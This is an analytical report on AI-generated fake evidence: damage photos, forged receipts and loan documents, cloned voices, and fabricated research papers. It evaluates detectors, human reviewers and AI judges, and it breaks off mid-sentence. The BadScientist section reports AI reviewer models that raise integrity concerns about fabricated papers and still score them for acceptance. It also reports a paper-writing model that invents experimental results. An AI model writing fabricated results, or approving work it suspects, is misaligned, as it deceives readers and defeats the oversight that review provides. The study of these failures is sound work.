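The professionals may also have overestimated what they could detect. Of the 300, 58% were very confident that they could detect edits to real photos, compared with 32% for deepfakes. But in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, existing detectors were barely better than guessing at telling edited photos from genuine ones. Insurers may use better commercial tools than the ones in that study, but 38% of Verisk's respondents complained that their tools miss too many fraudulent submissions.

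### Milliman's photo test

Milliman tested how well people detect manipulated damage photos. In *Accidents that never happened*, Gaweda, van Es and colleagues (2025) report that participants were only 50% accurate and that experienced professionals did no better than chance. Van der Laan explained that each participant judged twenty images as real or fake. The images included flat tyres, hail damage, broken bumpers and broken mirrors. Van der Laan gave the average score as 46%, slightly below the report's round figure, and said that neither age nor experience with AI and fraud detection made a significant difference.

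A score near 50% doesn't show whether people mostly accepted fakes or rejected genuine photos. Participants in SLED-1400, the test of real and generated damage photos, did somewhat better than guessing, but they could answer "unsure" and saw different pictures.

The test also left out most of what a claims handler normally has, such as the policy, the customer's history and a chance to ask questions. It supports the narrow conclusion that insurers shouldn't expect staff to catch good fakes by looking at them. Van der Laan still wants people to make the final decisions, partly because they notice contradictions that software may overlook. In one fake, a side mirror was broken, but a reflection elsewhere in the picture showed it intact.

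Gaweda and colleagues found mixed results for off-the-shelf detection software. Fraudsters can easily get around checks of a file's metadata, such as when a photo was taken and on what device. Many online detectors also require the insurer to upload sensitive customer data. This second problem is probably widespread, since 58% of Verisk's respondents said they used general consumer tools to detect AI images. Milliman, which advises insurers, recommends combining better procedures, technical checks and AI tools.

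### Who decided in three disputes

The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025) describes a London academic who left a rented Manhattan apartment early. The host accused her of causing more than £12,000 of damage and sent Airbnb evidence that included pictures of a cracked coffee table. Airbnb told her that "after careful review of the photos" she owed £5,314. She appealed, offering a witness to the state of the apartment and pointing out that the damage to the table differed between two pictures.

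Airbnb accepted the appeal five days after the newspaper asked about the case. It first credited the guest with £500, then offered £854, and finally refunded the full £4,269 she had paid for the booking. The company told the host that it could not verify his images, which is not the same as finding that AI had made or altered them. It also said that a specialist team reviews all available evidence, so by its own account people made the decision, though they may have used software.

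The team's main mistake was giving the photos too much weight. The different cracks in two photos of the same table were visible without a detector, and the team could have asked why one party's word and unverified photos should outweigh the other party's word and a witness. Replacing the team with an AI judge or adding a detector would not fix a process that gives photos so much weight.

*AI images fuel surge in fraud, heavy losses reported by Chinese businesses* (2025) explains that the major Chinese shopping platforms entitle buyers to a refund if they provide evidence that an item arrived damaged, spoiled or below standard. A fruit and vegetable seller from Jiaxing, in eastern China, at first took customers at their word, but had received several suspicious requests in recent months. A convincing photo of rotten fruit is enough to entitle the buyer to a refund, whether software or staff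 review the claim, because the rule treats the picture as proof.

At Boll & Branch, an American bedding company, a person recognised the forgery. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* reports that the chief executive, Scott Tannen, looked at a customer's photos of torn sheets and noticed that the rip did not look like frayed cotton. One photo also carried an AI watermark. A review of recent requests then found a handful of other images that appeared to be AI-generated. Tannen called the fakes "so blatantly AI" that he could hardly believe it. A company that finds only the blatant fakes will underestimate how many it receives.

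None of these three cases shows an AI judge approving a forgery. OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026) comes closer, as it describes fake damage photos on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac as undermining automated moderation. But it is an entry in an AI incident monitor whose summaries are AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of who or what decided any particular refund. The clearest accounts of software accepting such images are still in the interviews by Zhang and colleagues.

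### How often a flag would be right

Chinese authorities have launched AI tools to detect fake refund pictures, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026). The value of any such tool depends on its accuracy and on how common the fakes are.

Take 100,000 insurance claims, of which 1% rest on fabricated photos. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags 900 of the 1,000 fabricated claims. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 honest ones, which is 4,950. The share of its flags that are right is:

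900 ÷ (900 + 4,950) = 15.4%

A flag still carries information, because it raises the probability of fabrication from 1% to about 15%. But more than five out of six flagged customers are honest. The proportion changes sharply with the number of forgers:

| Claims resting on fabricated photos | Fabricated claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
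| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 48.6% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |

If fabricated photos were as common as Sprout.ai's claims handlers suspected altered documents were, between half and two-thirds of the detector's flags would be correct. Nobody has measured the true rate, so an insurer that buys this detector can't know which row of the table applies until it has investigated many flagged claims.

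The insurer can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold for flagging a claim. If the two bell curves of signal detection theory describe the detector well, a threshold that flags only 0.5% of honest claims would catch about 64% of fabricated ones. Among 100,000 claims at the 1% base rate, the detector would then flag about 637 fabricated claims and 495 honest ones, so 56% of its flags would be correct. It would miss about 363 fabricated claims, up from 100.

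These assumptions are generous. Yu and colleagues measured an average detection rate of 51.9% and an average false alarm rate of 5.6% for general AI models. At those rates, the same 100,000 claims would produce 519 correct flags and 5,544 wrong ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be right.

Having a person review the flagged photos would correct only some of the detector's mistakes and would add new ones. Suppose the reviewers make mistakes at the same rates as the SLED-1400 participants, who rejected 65.4% of fakes and 35.8% of genuine photos, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Of the original detector's 5,850 flags, they would uphold 589 against forgers and 1,772 against honest customers, so three-quarters of the customers still under suspicion would be honest. They would also clear 311 of the forgeries the detector had caught.

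A second check should therefore gather new evidence. Debevoise suggests site visits, original files, several photos from different angles with an object to show scale, and a live video call in which an adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. Van der Laan suggests using data recorded by the car. With the original detector, the insurer would have to make 6.5 extra checks for each forged claim among those flagged. Making that many video calls could be worthwhile to catch a forged £5,000 claim, but hardly a £50 one, and the checks would also keep honest customers waiting.

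A flag alone is also a poor reason to refuse payment. Many American property policies let the insurer void coverage if the customer intentionally misrepresents a material fact, but Debevoise notes that the insurer may have to prove intentional deception rather than a mistake or an aggressive estimate. When the proof is not definitive, insurers often pay the undisputed amount and deny the inflated part. If someone has enlarged a real dent with an image editor, this approach protects the customer's legitimate claim and removes most of the gain from the edit.

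### Honest claimants and genuine footage

Some honest customers will look suspicious because they used AI to edit an accurate photo. In the Verisk survey, 52% of consumers thought it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see, and 41% thought it acceptable to repair a blurry or damaged photo. A detector that responds to traces of an editing tool may flag these photos even though the damage is real.

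An AI editor that repairs a blurry photo may add invented detail, which is a problem for an insurer even when the customer means well. Customers may not see the difference between brightening a crack and letting software redraw it. Of the insurance professionals, 53% believed that at least half of the policyholders who alter photos or documents don't realise their edits may qualify as fraud. In *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, an opinion piece for the trade magazine Insurance Post, Hughes (2026) raises a similar concern about customers who use generative AI to help with their claims.

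In the same survey, 36% of consumers were concerned that a legitimate claim could be denied after a mistaken flag, and 35% of the professionals said that detection tools create too many false positives. These figures measure opinion, not the rate of wrongful denials, which an insurer could measure only by following up with the customers it refused.

People may also have begun to dismiss genuine recordings. In *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries*, O'Hanlon (2026) reports that Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the British claims firm Woodgate & Clark, worries that people are writing off real claim footage as AI. This is one investigator's concern, and the closest thing to a measurement is the share of genuine photos that SLED-1400 participants rejected. However, those participants knew to expect fakes, and most people watching claim footage don't.

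Claimants can also try to discredit genuine recordings by calling them fake. Clyde & Co's *Food delivery driver's fake dog bite claim lands him bill for £5,000* (2023) describes a driver who filed an injury claim worth up to £3,000 against a dog's owners. Security camera footage showed the dog greeting him with a wagging tail, and medical examinations found no sign of the deep scratches he had described. The driver said someone had "doctored" the video. The judge dismissed his case as fundamentally dishonest and ordered him to pay £4,788.90 in costs.

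The judge could compare the video with the medical evidence and the family's account. A claims model given only the footage and a detector's score would have less evidence to weigh, and an insurer whose software discards doubtful recordings could lose evidence it needs. Aviva reports a case in which fraudsters caused a collision and claimed £470,000 for injuries and hire cars. The case collapsed when video showed that none of the witnesses in court had been at the scene.

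## Forged documents and cloned voices

An insurer may want a receipt as well as a photo before it pays for a broken mug. A fake photo only needs a crack that looks right, but a fake receipt also needs prices that add up, a date that fits the claim, and a shop that could have made the sale. An AI judge can therefore check both the image of a document and its content.

An image of a forged document often contains fewer signs of forgery than a fake photo. Detectors of generated pictures mostly rely on faint irregularities in texture and fine detail, but much of a document is blank paper and the rest is sharp lettering. A forger who edits a genuine receipt may also need to change only one digit.

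### Image detectors tested on documents

In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test set, AIGDoc, to measure how well detectors work on documents. They first compared 545 photos of documents, such as books, receipts and tickets, with 545 ordinary photos. Five generators redrew or reconstructed every picture at the same settings. A detector that responded only to traces of generation should have done equally well on both groups.

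The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of genuine images. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Fake photos caught | Fake documents caught | AUC, photos | AUC, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 72.7% | 59.4% | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| B-Free | 65.3% | 51.5% | 88.1% | 84.2% |
| MIRROR | 56.2% | 49.4% | 81.8% | 78.1% |
| OmniAID | 38.0% | 29.5% | 74.8% | 62.0% |
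| DRCT | 14.4% | 19.0% | 69.8% | 68.4% |
| Effort | 2.9% | 5.3% | 55.7% | 40.5% |

The AUC fell for all six detectors, by about seven points on average. DRCT and Effort caught slightly more fake documents than fake photos, but they missed more than four-fifths of both.

Detectors miss some forged documents partly because many examine only a small square from the centre of an image, which on a receipt may be mostly blank paper. Fu and colleagues scored 25 squares from each fake and found that the most suspicious square differed more from the central one in documents than in photos. One detector, DDA, caught 44.6% of fakes when given squares without text and 63.1% when given squares dense with text.

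Dense text also lowers the scores of both genuine and fake documents, so a threshold that suits photos can be too high for documents. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, B-Free caught fewer fakes in text-heavy squares than in blank ones, even though it told fake from genuine better in the text-heavy squares. An insurer that buys a detector should set the threshold using its own genuine paperwork.

The full AIGDoc set has about 27,000 fakes in three groups, made with 13 generation methods. The first group contains new documents that five generators made from a multimodal model's detailed descriptions of genuine ones, including their layout and wording. The second contains photographed documents that ten image editors altered. The model picked out fields such as amounts and dates and wrote the instructions for changing them. The third contains similar edits, by two editors, to images of documents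 that were digital from the start.

Each group has as many genuine images as fakes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. These are the averages for the nine existing detectors, with one that Fu and colleagues trained on documents:

| Detector | Wholly generated | Edited photos of documents | Edited digital documents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 51.2% | 50.9% | 48.0% | 50.6% |
| DRCT | 54.3% | 53.2% | 35.9% | 51.4% |
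| MIRROR | 53.9% | 53.2% | 50.6% | 53.1% |
| SICA | 57.1% | 56.9% | 29.6% | 53.7% |
| OmniAID | 53.5% | 55.8% | 50.0% | 54.4% |
| Effort | 70.1% | 55.0% | 37.3% | 57.3% |
| DDA | 70.9% | 72.2% | 24.3% | 66.1% |
| B-Free | 72.4% | 72.4% | 24.1% | 66.7% |
| PROBE | 73.5% | 75.0% | 37.6% | 70.2% |
| Trained on documents | 84.8% | 91.0% | 57.8% | 85.3% |

SICA did little better than guessing, although its makers designed it to detect document forgery as well as generated images. PROBE averaged 70.2%, but its accuracy varied widely. In the test of wholly generated documents, it was right on 99.5% of images from Seedream 4.5 but only 51.2% of those from GPT-Image-2. As with photos of damage, a forger can choose a generator that the detector handles poorly.

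The results on digital documents are stranger, because several detectors did much worse than guessing. On Nano-Banana-2's edits, PROBE's AUC was 0.0%, so practically every genuine document scored as more suspicious than every edited one. The detector picked up a real difference between the two groups but scored it in the wrong direction. Lenders and expense systems receive many digital documents, and a detector with this fault would mostly flag the ones from honest people.

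Training on documents and analysing the square with the most text, instead of the central one, both helped a lot. But even the best version was only 60.6% accurate on Nano-Banana-2's edits of photographed documents and 50.0% on its edits of digital ones.

### General models on screenshots and paperwork

AIGDoc did not test general AI models, which are more likely to act as judges. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested three on screenshots and photographed or scanned papers in 28 languages. GPT-5.4 caught 93.3% of GPT-Image-2's fake natural scenes without text, but only 37.8% of its text-rich fakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 87.3% to 50.9% and Gemini 3 Pro from 73.3% to 55.1%. The models wrongly flagged between 1.2% and 6.6% of genuine text-rich images. They tended to accept documents as genuine, much as they had accepted photos of damage.

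Zhang, Miao and colleagues also report that accuracy drops steeply as images contain more text, from 91.8% to 54.5% for one older detector. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because that detector called nearly every image real, so its accuracy in any group mostly reflects the share of genuine images. The results of several such detectors are consistent with about 90% of the images with little text being genuine, compared with about 40% of those with a lot. The controlled comparison by Fu and colleagues is a better guide to the effect of text.

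Ordinary handling of a file can also make a detector unreliable. When Zhang, Miao and colleagues compressed the images as JPEGs, the detector DFFreq went from catching 32.5% of fakes to none. When they added visual noise, it flagged 98.8% of the genuine images as fake. A claims portal that compresses uploads to save space could therefore stop its own detector from catching fakes.

### Fake receipts in expense claims

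Expense software already decides many small claims without human review. According to the investor research firm Sacra, a system from AppZen reads every receipt, compares the expense with company policy and outside data, and gives it a risk score. It approves low-risk expenses automatically and sends only the exceptions to human auditors.

AppZen is also the source of the most widely quoted figures on fake receipts. None of the fraudulent documents its software flagged in March 2025 were AI-generated receipts. By that September the share was about 14%, according to ICAEW (2025), the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports that it reached 70.8% by mid-May 2026. That figure is based on 1,471 receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, totaling $148,143, or about $101 per receipt.

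The 70.8% is a share of detected fakes, not of all receipts. It shows that forgers who get caught have switched from templates to AI, but it doesn't measure how much fraud there is. AppZen's technology chief, Kunal Verma, said in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes remain an extremely small percentage of all receipts. He also said the amounts are deliberately kept below most companies' limits for automatic approval. One employee submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50.

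A survey for Emburse, another expense software company, suggests a much bigger problem. Four in ten American employees said they had used AI to generate a fake receipt (O'Bannon, 2026, *Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI*). PYMNTS breaks this down into 19% who invented a purchase, 15% who inflated a real expense and 6% who recreated a lost receipt. These are probably shares of everyone surveyed, since they add up to 40%.

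The survey is hard to reconcile with AppZen's count of about four offenders per company. The survey may have exaggerated the practice, or AppZen's software may miss most fakes. Concern about fraud helps both companies sell their products. An audit of randomly chosen receipts would help show how common fakes are, as a similar audit would for insurance claims.

Authentication can't settle a claim by itself, as the employees who recreated lost receipts also show. If the purchase was real and the amount is right, the company owes the money even though the receipt is fake, so a reviewer who correctly rejects the receipt might still be wrong to reject the claim.

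### What content checks can catch

The simplest way to check a document's content is to check its arithmetic. For *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write the text of receipts and an OpenAI image model turn it into realistic photos. The image model drew the numbers as shapes without calculating anything, so subtotals often didn't match the items and taxes didn't match the stated rate.

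The researchers gave 935 of these receipts and 300 genuine ones to five multimodal models and told them to check the sums, the plausibility of the details and the look of the image. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an F1 score of 0.975. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are right. Because three-quarters of the receipts were fake, a model that flagged everything would have scored 0.86. Grok 4 came close to flagging everything, including 90.3% of the genuine receipts, while Llama 4 Scout missed 89% of the fakes. Thirty human annotators noticed visual flaws better than most of the models but identified fakes less well than Claude, since people can't spot a wrong subtotal without adding up the items. The participants in SLED-1400 had also judged receipts by their look.

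A forger can get around this check with a calculator. Image models are also getting better at reproducing text. In *TextFake*, software read back 70.0% of the key figures and names exactly as GPT-Image-2 was supposed to draw them, compared with 41.8% for Qwen-Image-2. Editing a genuine receipt is safer for the forger, because most of the numbers stay as the shop printed them. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a study in which researchers used GPT-Image-2 to change totals, dates and transaction numbers in more than 3,000 documents. People identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time.

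Some forgeries contain no AI-generated imagery for an image detector to find. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to create 134 such forgeries for three fictitious loan applicants from 47 genuine PDFs, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms. The agents replaced the holder's name, address and account numbers inside the files and kept the original fonts and layout. They left the amounts and dates unchanged, so the arithmetic was as sound as in the originals.

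Three experienced loan reviewers each received one applicant's package, without a warning that it was forged. They identified something the agents had changed in only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%). All 14 concerned mismatched identifiers, such as two different account numbers on one statement. The reviewers also complained about cropped-looking transactions and uneven backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same features.

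| Mismatched identifiers | Judgements | Pointed to a real edit |
|---|---|---|
| Within one document | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only between documents | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

The editing process had created these mismatches by accident, and the researchers knowingly left them in. The reviewers did badly at the tedious job of comparing identifiers, but software that compared every one might have found a problem in up to 101 of the 132 files. A more careful forger would remove the mismatches, though, and the reviewers caught none of the 31 files without them. The study had three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison, so it can't establish a general detection rate or show how often such checks would raise false alarms.

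Both receipt-and-loan studies come from teams at Scam.ai, a company that sells fraud detection. Their most useful result, however, doesn't favour image detectors, because content exposed the forgeries more often than appearance did.

*Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes using language models to write plausibility checks as short programs. A program that adds up a receipt gives the same answer every time, while a language model judging the receipt directly may not.

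Duplicate checks catch an employee who claims the same dinner twice, but they fail if the second copy of the receipt has a new date and total. AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts* warns that basic checks can't handle cleverly reused documents. Duplicate checks also miss newly generated receipts, which have no earlier copy to match.

Outside records are harder to forge. In *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting*, Thornton, Aljuaid and colleagues list checks that accountants already use, such as matching payments to bank records, verifying suppliers and comparing invoices with purchase orders. They add that a forger can also use AI to imitate a supplier's invoice numbering and write a plausible email thread to accompany the invoice. The Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* describes a "ghost vendor", a supplier that doesn't exist but has a long paper trail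 written by a language model. A judge that only compares these documents with one another will find them consistent.

Confirmation with the issuer breaks this circle if the judge finds the contact details independently. The merchant can look up the sale, the bank the statement, and the clinic the medical record, if privacy rules allow it. The table sets out what each check would probably catch and miss:

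| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Image detector | Fakes from generators it can recognise | Text edited inside a PDF; unfamiliar generators |
| Arithmetic and consistency | Wrong totals, mismatched account numbers | Careful forgeries; a false but consistent story |
| Duplicate search | The same document submitted twice | New fakes; reused documents with altered details |
| Bank or card records | Purchases that never happened, inflated amounts | Cash purchases; private spending presented as business |
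| Confirmation with the issuer | Documents the issuer never produced, or that someone altered later | Dishonest or invented issuers |

Electronic invoicing makes confirmation almost automatic, because the supplier's system sends the invoice directly to the customer's system. An expert quoted by ICAEW says this "essentially eradicates" the risk from AI-generated fake invoices. Thornton and colleagues are more cautious, noting that many small businesses still use manual invoices and that a dishonest employee or someone with stolen login details can put false data into the system.

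Calling the merchant about every $50 receipt would cost too much, but calling about a few could deter repeat offenders. Suppose a company confirms a random 5% of receipts and the merchant always exposes a fake. The chance of catching at least one of the 45 fakes that AppZen's example employee submitted would be:

1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 90%

An employee who submits a single fake receipt would face only a 5% risk. The sample must include receipts below the automatic-approval limit, since forgers target those.

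### Identity papers

Identity documents have physical defences that receipts lack. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* finds that image generators reproduce the general appearance of these documents but not their fine material details and security features. The generated cards had unstable lettering and overly smooth textures. The study concludes that people currently overestimate the risk of fully authentic-looking forgeries, especially when checks examine material and texture.

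This is more reassuring for a border officer holding the card than for a website that accepts a blurry phone photo. A poor photo hides texture on genuine cards too, so the website can't treat missing texture as proof of forgery. These findings cover what generators can produce, but don't measure the share of fakes that commercial identity checks accept.

As with a loan file, the surest check is to ask the issuer whether it gave that number to that person. Even if it did, the applicant might be using someone else's genuine card, so the check also has to link the card to the applicant.

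### The recording of a school principal

Voice recordings can harm people before anyone authenticates them. On January 17, 2024, a clip began circulating in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in private. *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports that the clip spread widely online, including on an Instagram account with 261,000 followers.

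Angry calls flooded the school, and police patrolled Eiswert's home because of threats, according to the Associated Press' *Former school athletic director gets 4 months in jail* (2025). Eiswert said from the start that he believed the recording was fake. GZERO Media reports that he had to leave the school temporarily.

Experts later concluded that AI had generated the clip. Police and prosecutors said the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had made it. Eiswert had told Darien the school would not renew his contract, and had raised concerns about $1,900 in school funds paid to Darien's roommate. Police also alleged that Darien had used the school's internet connection to search for AI tools. They arrested him 99 days after the clip began to spread, on April 25. He entered an Alford plea to disturbing school operations, meaning he acknowledged the evidence against him without admitting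 guilt, and received four months in jail.

The clip misled many of the people who heard it online and called the school. The school system may have removed Eiswert either because it believed the recording or because the threats made it unsafe for him to stay. Eiswert later sued, alleging that the school system had refused to correct the record. The Baltimore Banner reports that the parties settled on undisclosed terms.

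No AI judge took part in the case, but one given only the clip would have lacked much of the useful evidence, including the motive and the alleged searches. The school system could also have given the clip little weight, without deciding whether it was fake, until someone found out who had recorded it and where.

### How automated checks judge a voice

A typical voice-cloning system turns a sample of someone's speech into a list of numbers that describes the voice. A speech generator then uses these numbers to produce audio of that voice reading a new script. The Associated Press notes that even a short recording is enough.

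An automatic speaker check uses a similar list of numbers for a different purpose. It makes one list, a, from a known recording of the person and another, b, from the new recording, and often compares them by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

A speaker check compares two voices and accepts them as a match if the result exceeds a threshold. This is a poor test for forgery, because a good clone is designed to match. A speaker check on the Pikesville clip might have strengthened the case against Eiswert.

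An audio deepfake detector estimates whether a machine produced the speech in a recording. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) built detectors on large speech models such as WavLM and Whisper, which had already learned general patterns from many recordings. With further training on genuine and fake speech, a detector learns which patterns separate the two. It then scores each new recording, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict.

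Test results for audio deepfake detectors depend heavily on the recordings used. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, explain that a single rate gives too much weight to generators that supplied many samples. For example, a hypothetical detector that catches 99% of 9,000 clips from an old generator and 40% of 1,000 clips from a new one catches 93.1% overall, a figure that would badly mislead someone facing a forger who uses the new generator.

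Kwok and colleagues also criticise the genuine speech used in most tests, which is often people reading clearly in one setting. A secretly recorded argument in a noisy office sounds very different, and a detector might mistake that difference for a sign of forgery. Their own test therefore covers more than 150 speech generators and nine kinds of genuine speech, and averages the error rates so that no single source dominates.

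### Recordings from outside the laboratory

Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested detectors on fakes already in circulation, collected from social media, detection platforms and public submissions. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that the AUC of leading audio detectors was about 50% lower on this benchmark than on earlier ones. Taken literally, that drop would reduce a nearly perfect detector to guessing. The paper also notes that the benchmark has no fakes from newer speech generators such as Dia2 and Maya1, so it doesn't measure how well detectors handle them.

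Reported scores for commercial detectors have since been much higher. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper about one vendor's product, cites an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Podonos on which 13 systems scored above 95%. A different company's detector ranked first in September. These scores and the 2024 results come from tests on different recordings, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. An employer with a muffled clip of unknown origin would still need to know how often the detector labels similar genuine recordings as fake.

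Forgers can also adjust their fakes to evade detectors. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes ImageCLEF 2026, a contest that includes this kind of adjustment. Some teams clone the voices of 16 speakers and earn points for evading detectors and for audio quality, including similarity to the real voice. Other teams try to detect the fakes without knowing in advance which generators produced them. This setup is closer to a real dispute than a test on a fixed collection of old fakes.

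*Investigating the Viability of Employing Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) considers language models that accept audio as deepfake detectors, and *SARA* (2026) stress-tests their reasoning in the same task. Both papers concern authentication. There seems to be no published test in which an AI judge has to decide a complaint supported by a cloned voice, so nobody knows how often such a recording would change the verdict.

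A test could give a model the same workplace complaint with a genuine recording, with a cloned one, and with no recording. It should also include a version with only a written transcript. If a system transcribes speech before passing it to a language model, that model cannot use the sound to detect a fake voice.

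## Fabricated research papers before AI reviewers

Peer reviewers usually judge an experiment from its authors' written account and seldom see the raw data. A language model can now write a complete paper about experiments that nobody ran, with tables and graphs of invented results. If another language model reviews that paper, the paper may be accepted without anyone checking that the experiments took place.

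### The BadScientist experiment

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured how often fabricated papers would get past AI reviewers. Their paper-writing program, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, took a topic in AI research, made up results, drew graphs from them and wrote the text. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then scored each paper. They saw only the paper and could not run experiments.

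The program covered 25 topics and wrote about 100 papers under each of six sets of instructions. Five sets each called for a different feature: unusually large improvements over earlier methods, comparisons that favoured the new method, a show of statistical rigour with code promised for later, flawless presentation, or a proof with a hidden gap. The sixth set combined all five.

To decide which scores should count as acceptance, the researchers ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Accepting papers with an average score of at least 7 came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of 31.73%. A more lenient threshold, 6.67, was the lowest for which they estimated that ICLR had accepted at least half of the papers at or above it.

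| Instructions to the program | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Show of statistical rigour | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Flawless presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

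The stricter threshold should accept roughly 32% of real submissions. Fabricated papers with favourable comparisons were accepted no more often than that, but those claiming very large improvements were accepted more than twice as often. The well-known 82% figure depends on the lenient threshold. Reviewers give whole-number scores, so the two thresholds differ by one point from one reviewer, and many of the fabricated papers must have had borderline scores.

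The experiment had no honest papers written by GPT-5 for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the invented results and how much from GPT-5's writing style. The program also had no information about the reviewers and got no feedback, whereas a real forger could test several drafts on publicly available models and submit the one they rated highest.

### Reviewers who raised concerns and accepted anyway

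GPT-5 also read the reviews and marked those that raised concerns about research integrity. Some reviewers raised such a concern and still gave a score high enough for acceptance, which Jiang and colleagues call concern-acceptance conflict. They report its rate for each model and set of instructions. Together, their percentages imply approximately these counts:

| Reviewer | Papers on which it raised a concern, of about 516 | Of those, papers it scored high enough to accept |
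|---|---|---|
| o3 | 179 | 61 (34%) |
| o4-mini | 27 | 22 (81%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 22 | 11 (50%) |

The highest published rates are the least reliable. Under three sets of instructions, o4-mini gave acceptable scores to 100% of the papers it raised concerns about, but each of those figures covers only two to five papers. The result for o3 is more reliable because o3 raised most of the concerns. It gave acceptable scores to about a third of the papers it flagged.

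The paper doesn't report how often each model gave a high score when it raised no concern, so these rates can't show whether raising a concern affected the score. Since o4-mini gave high scores in general, its conflict rate may mostly reflect leniency.

Even when o3 marked a suspicious paper down, the panel could accept it. If o3 gave a paper 5 and the other two reviewers gave it 8, the average would be 7. The panel would have partly succeeded at authentication, because one reviewer suspected the evidence, but failed at weighing, because that suspicion counted only as one low score among three.

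### Asking reviewers to look for fabrication

Jiang and colleagues tried two defences on 50 real ICLR submissions and 50 fabricated papers. In the first, the reviewers wrote a normal review and also had to say whether the paper was at risk of being fabricated, quoting evidence. In the second, they only looked for fabrication.

Adding the detection task to the review raised the share of papers with at least one warning from 57.3% to 86.0%. The set contained 50 fabricated papers, so at least 36 of the 86 papers with a warning were genuine. The acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44% at the stricter threshold and from 37% to 58% at the lenient one.

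The researchers present the rise in acceptances as a paradox, but their figures combine genuine and fabricated papers. The 16 extra acceptances at the stricter bar could all have been genuine papers, which would be an improvement, or all fabricated ones. The result shows that more warnings didn't make the panel stricter overall, but not that the defence let more fabricated papers through.

The starting figure of 28% is also puzzlingly low. In the main experiment, the panel accepted about 47% of fabricated papers on average, and the acceptance threshold should admit about 32% of genuine ones. The acceptance rate for a set with 50 of each should therefore have been about 40%. Either these fabricated papers were weaker than usual or the reviewers were harder on these genuine papers.

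The fabrication labels themselves are easier to interpret, because the researchers report them separately for the two kinds of paper:

| Reviewer | Task | Fabricated papers flagged | Genuine papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Review and detect | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3 | Detect only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 57% |
| o4-mini | Review and detect | 0% | 8.0% | 46% |
| o4-mini | Detect only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 45% |
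| GPT-4.1 | Review and detect | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Detect only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 56% |

The best accuracy, 67%, came from o3 when it reviewed and looked for fabrication at the same time. When detection was its only task, its accuracy fell to 57% because its decision criterion moved from about −0.4 to −1.5 and it called nearly everything fabricated. Its ability to tell fabricated papers from genuine ones hardly changed, with a d′ of about 1.0 in both cases. The other two models had little or no ability to detect these forgeries under either prompt.

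Jiang and colleagues recommend that conferences require a senior reviewer's approval before accepting a flagged paper. This would prevent a warning from being lost in the panel's average, but o3's flags are too unreliable to be given much weight. If 1% of 10,000 submissions were fabricated, o3 at its most accurate would flag about 82 forgeries and 4,445 genuine papers. Fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct, and senior reviewers would have to look at almost half of all submissions.

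### Why averaging more reviewers would not help

The paper includes a mathematical guarantee about panels of reviewers, which is correct but easy to misread. Suppose that M reviewers score a paper independently on a scale from a to b, and that each score varies randomly with variance σ². Let γ be the distance between the acceptance bar and the average score that such reviewers would give in the long run. Then:

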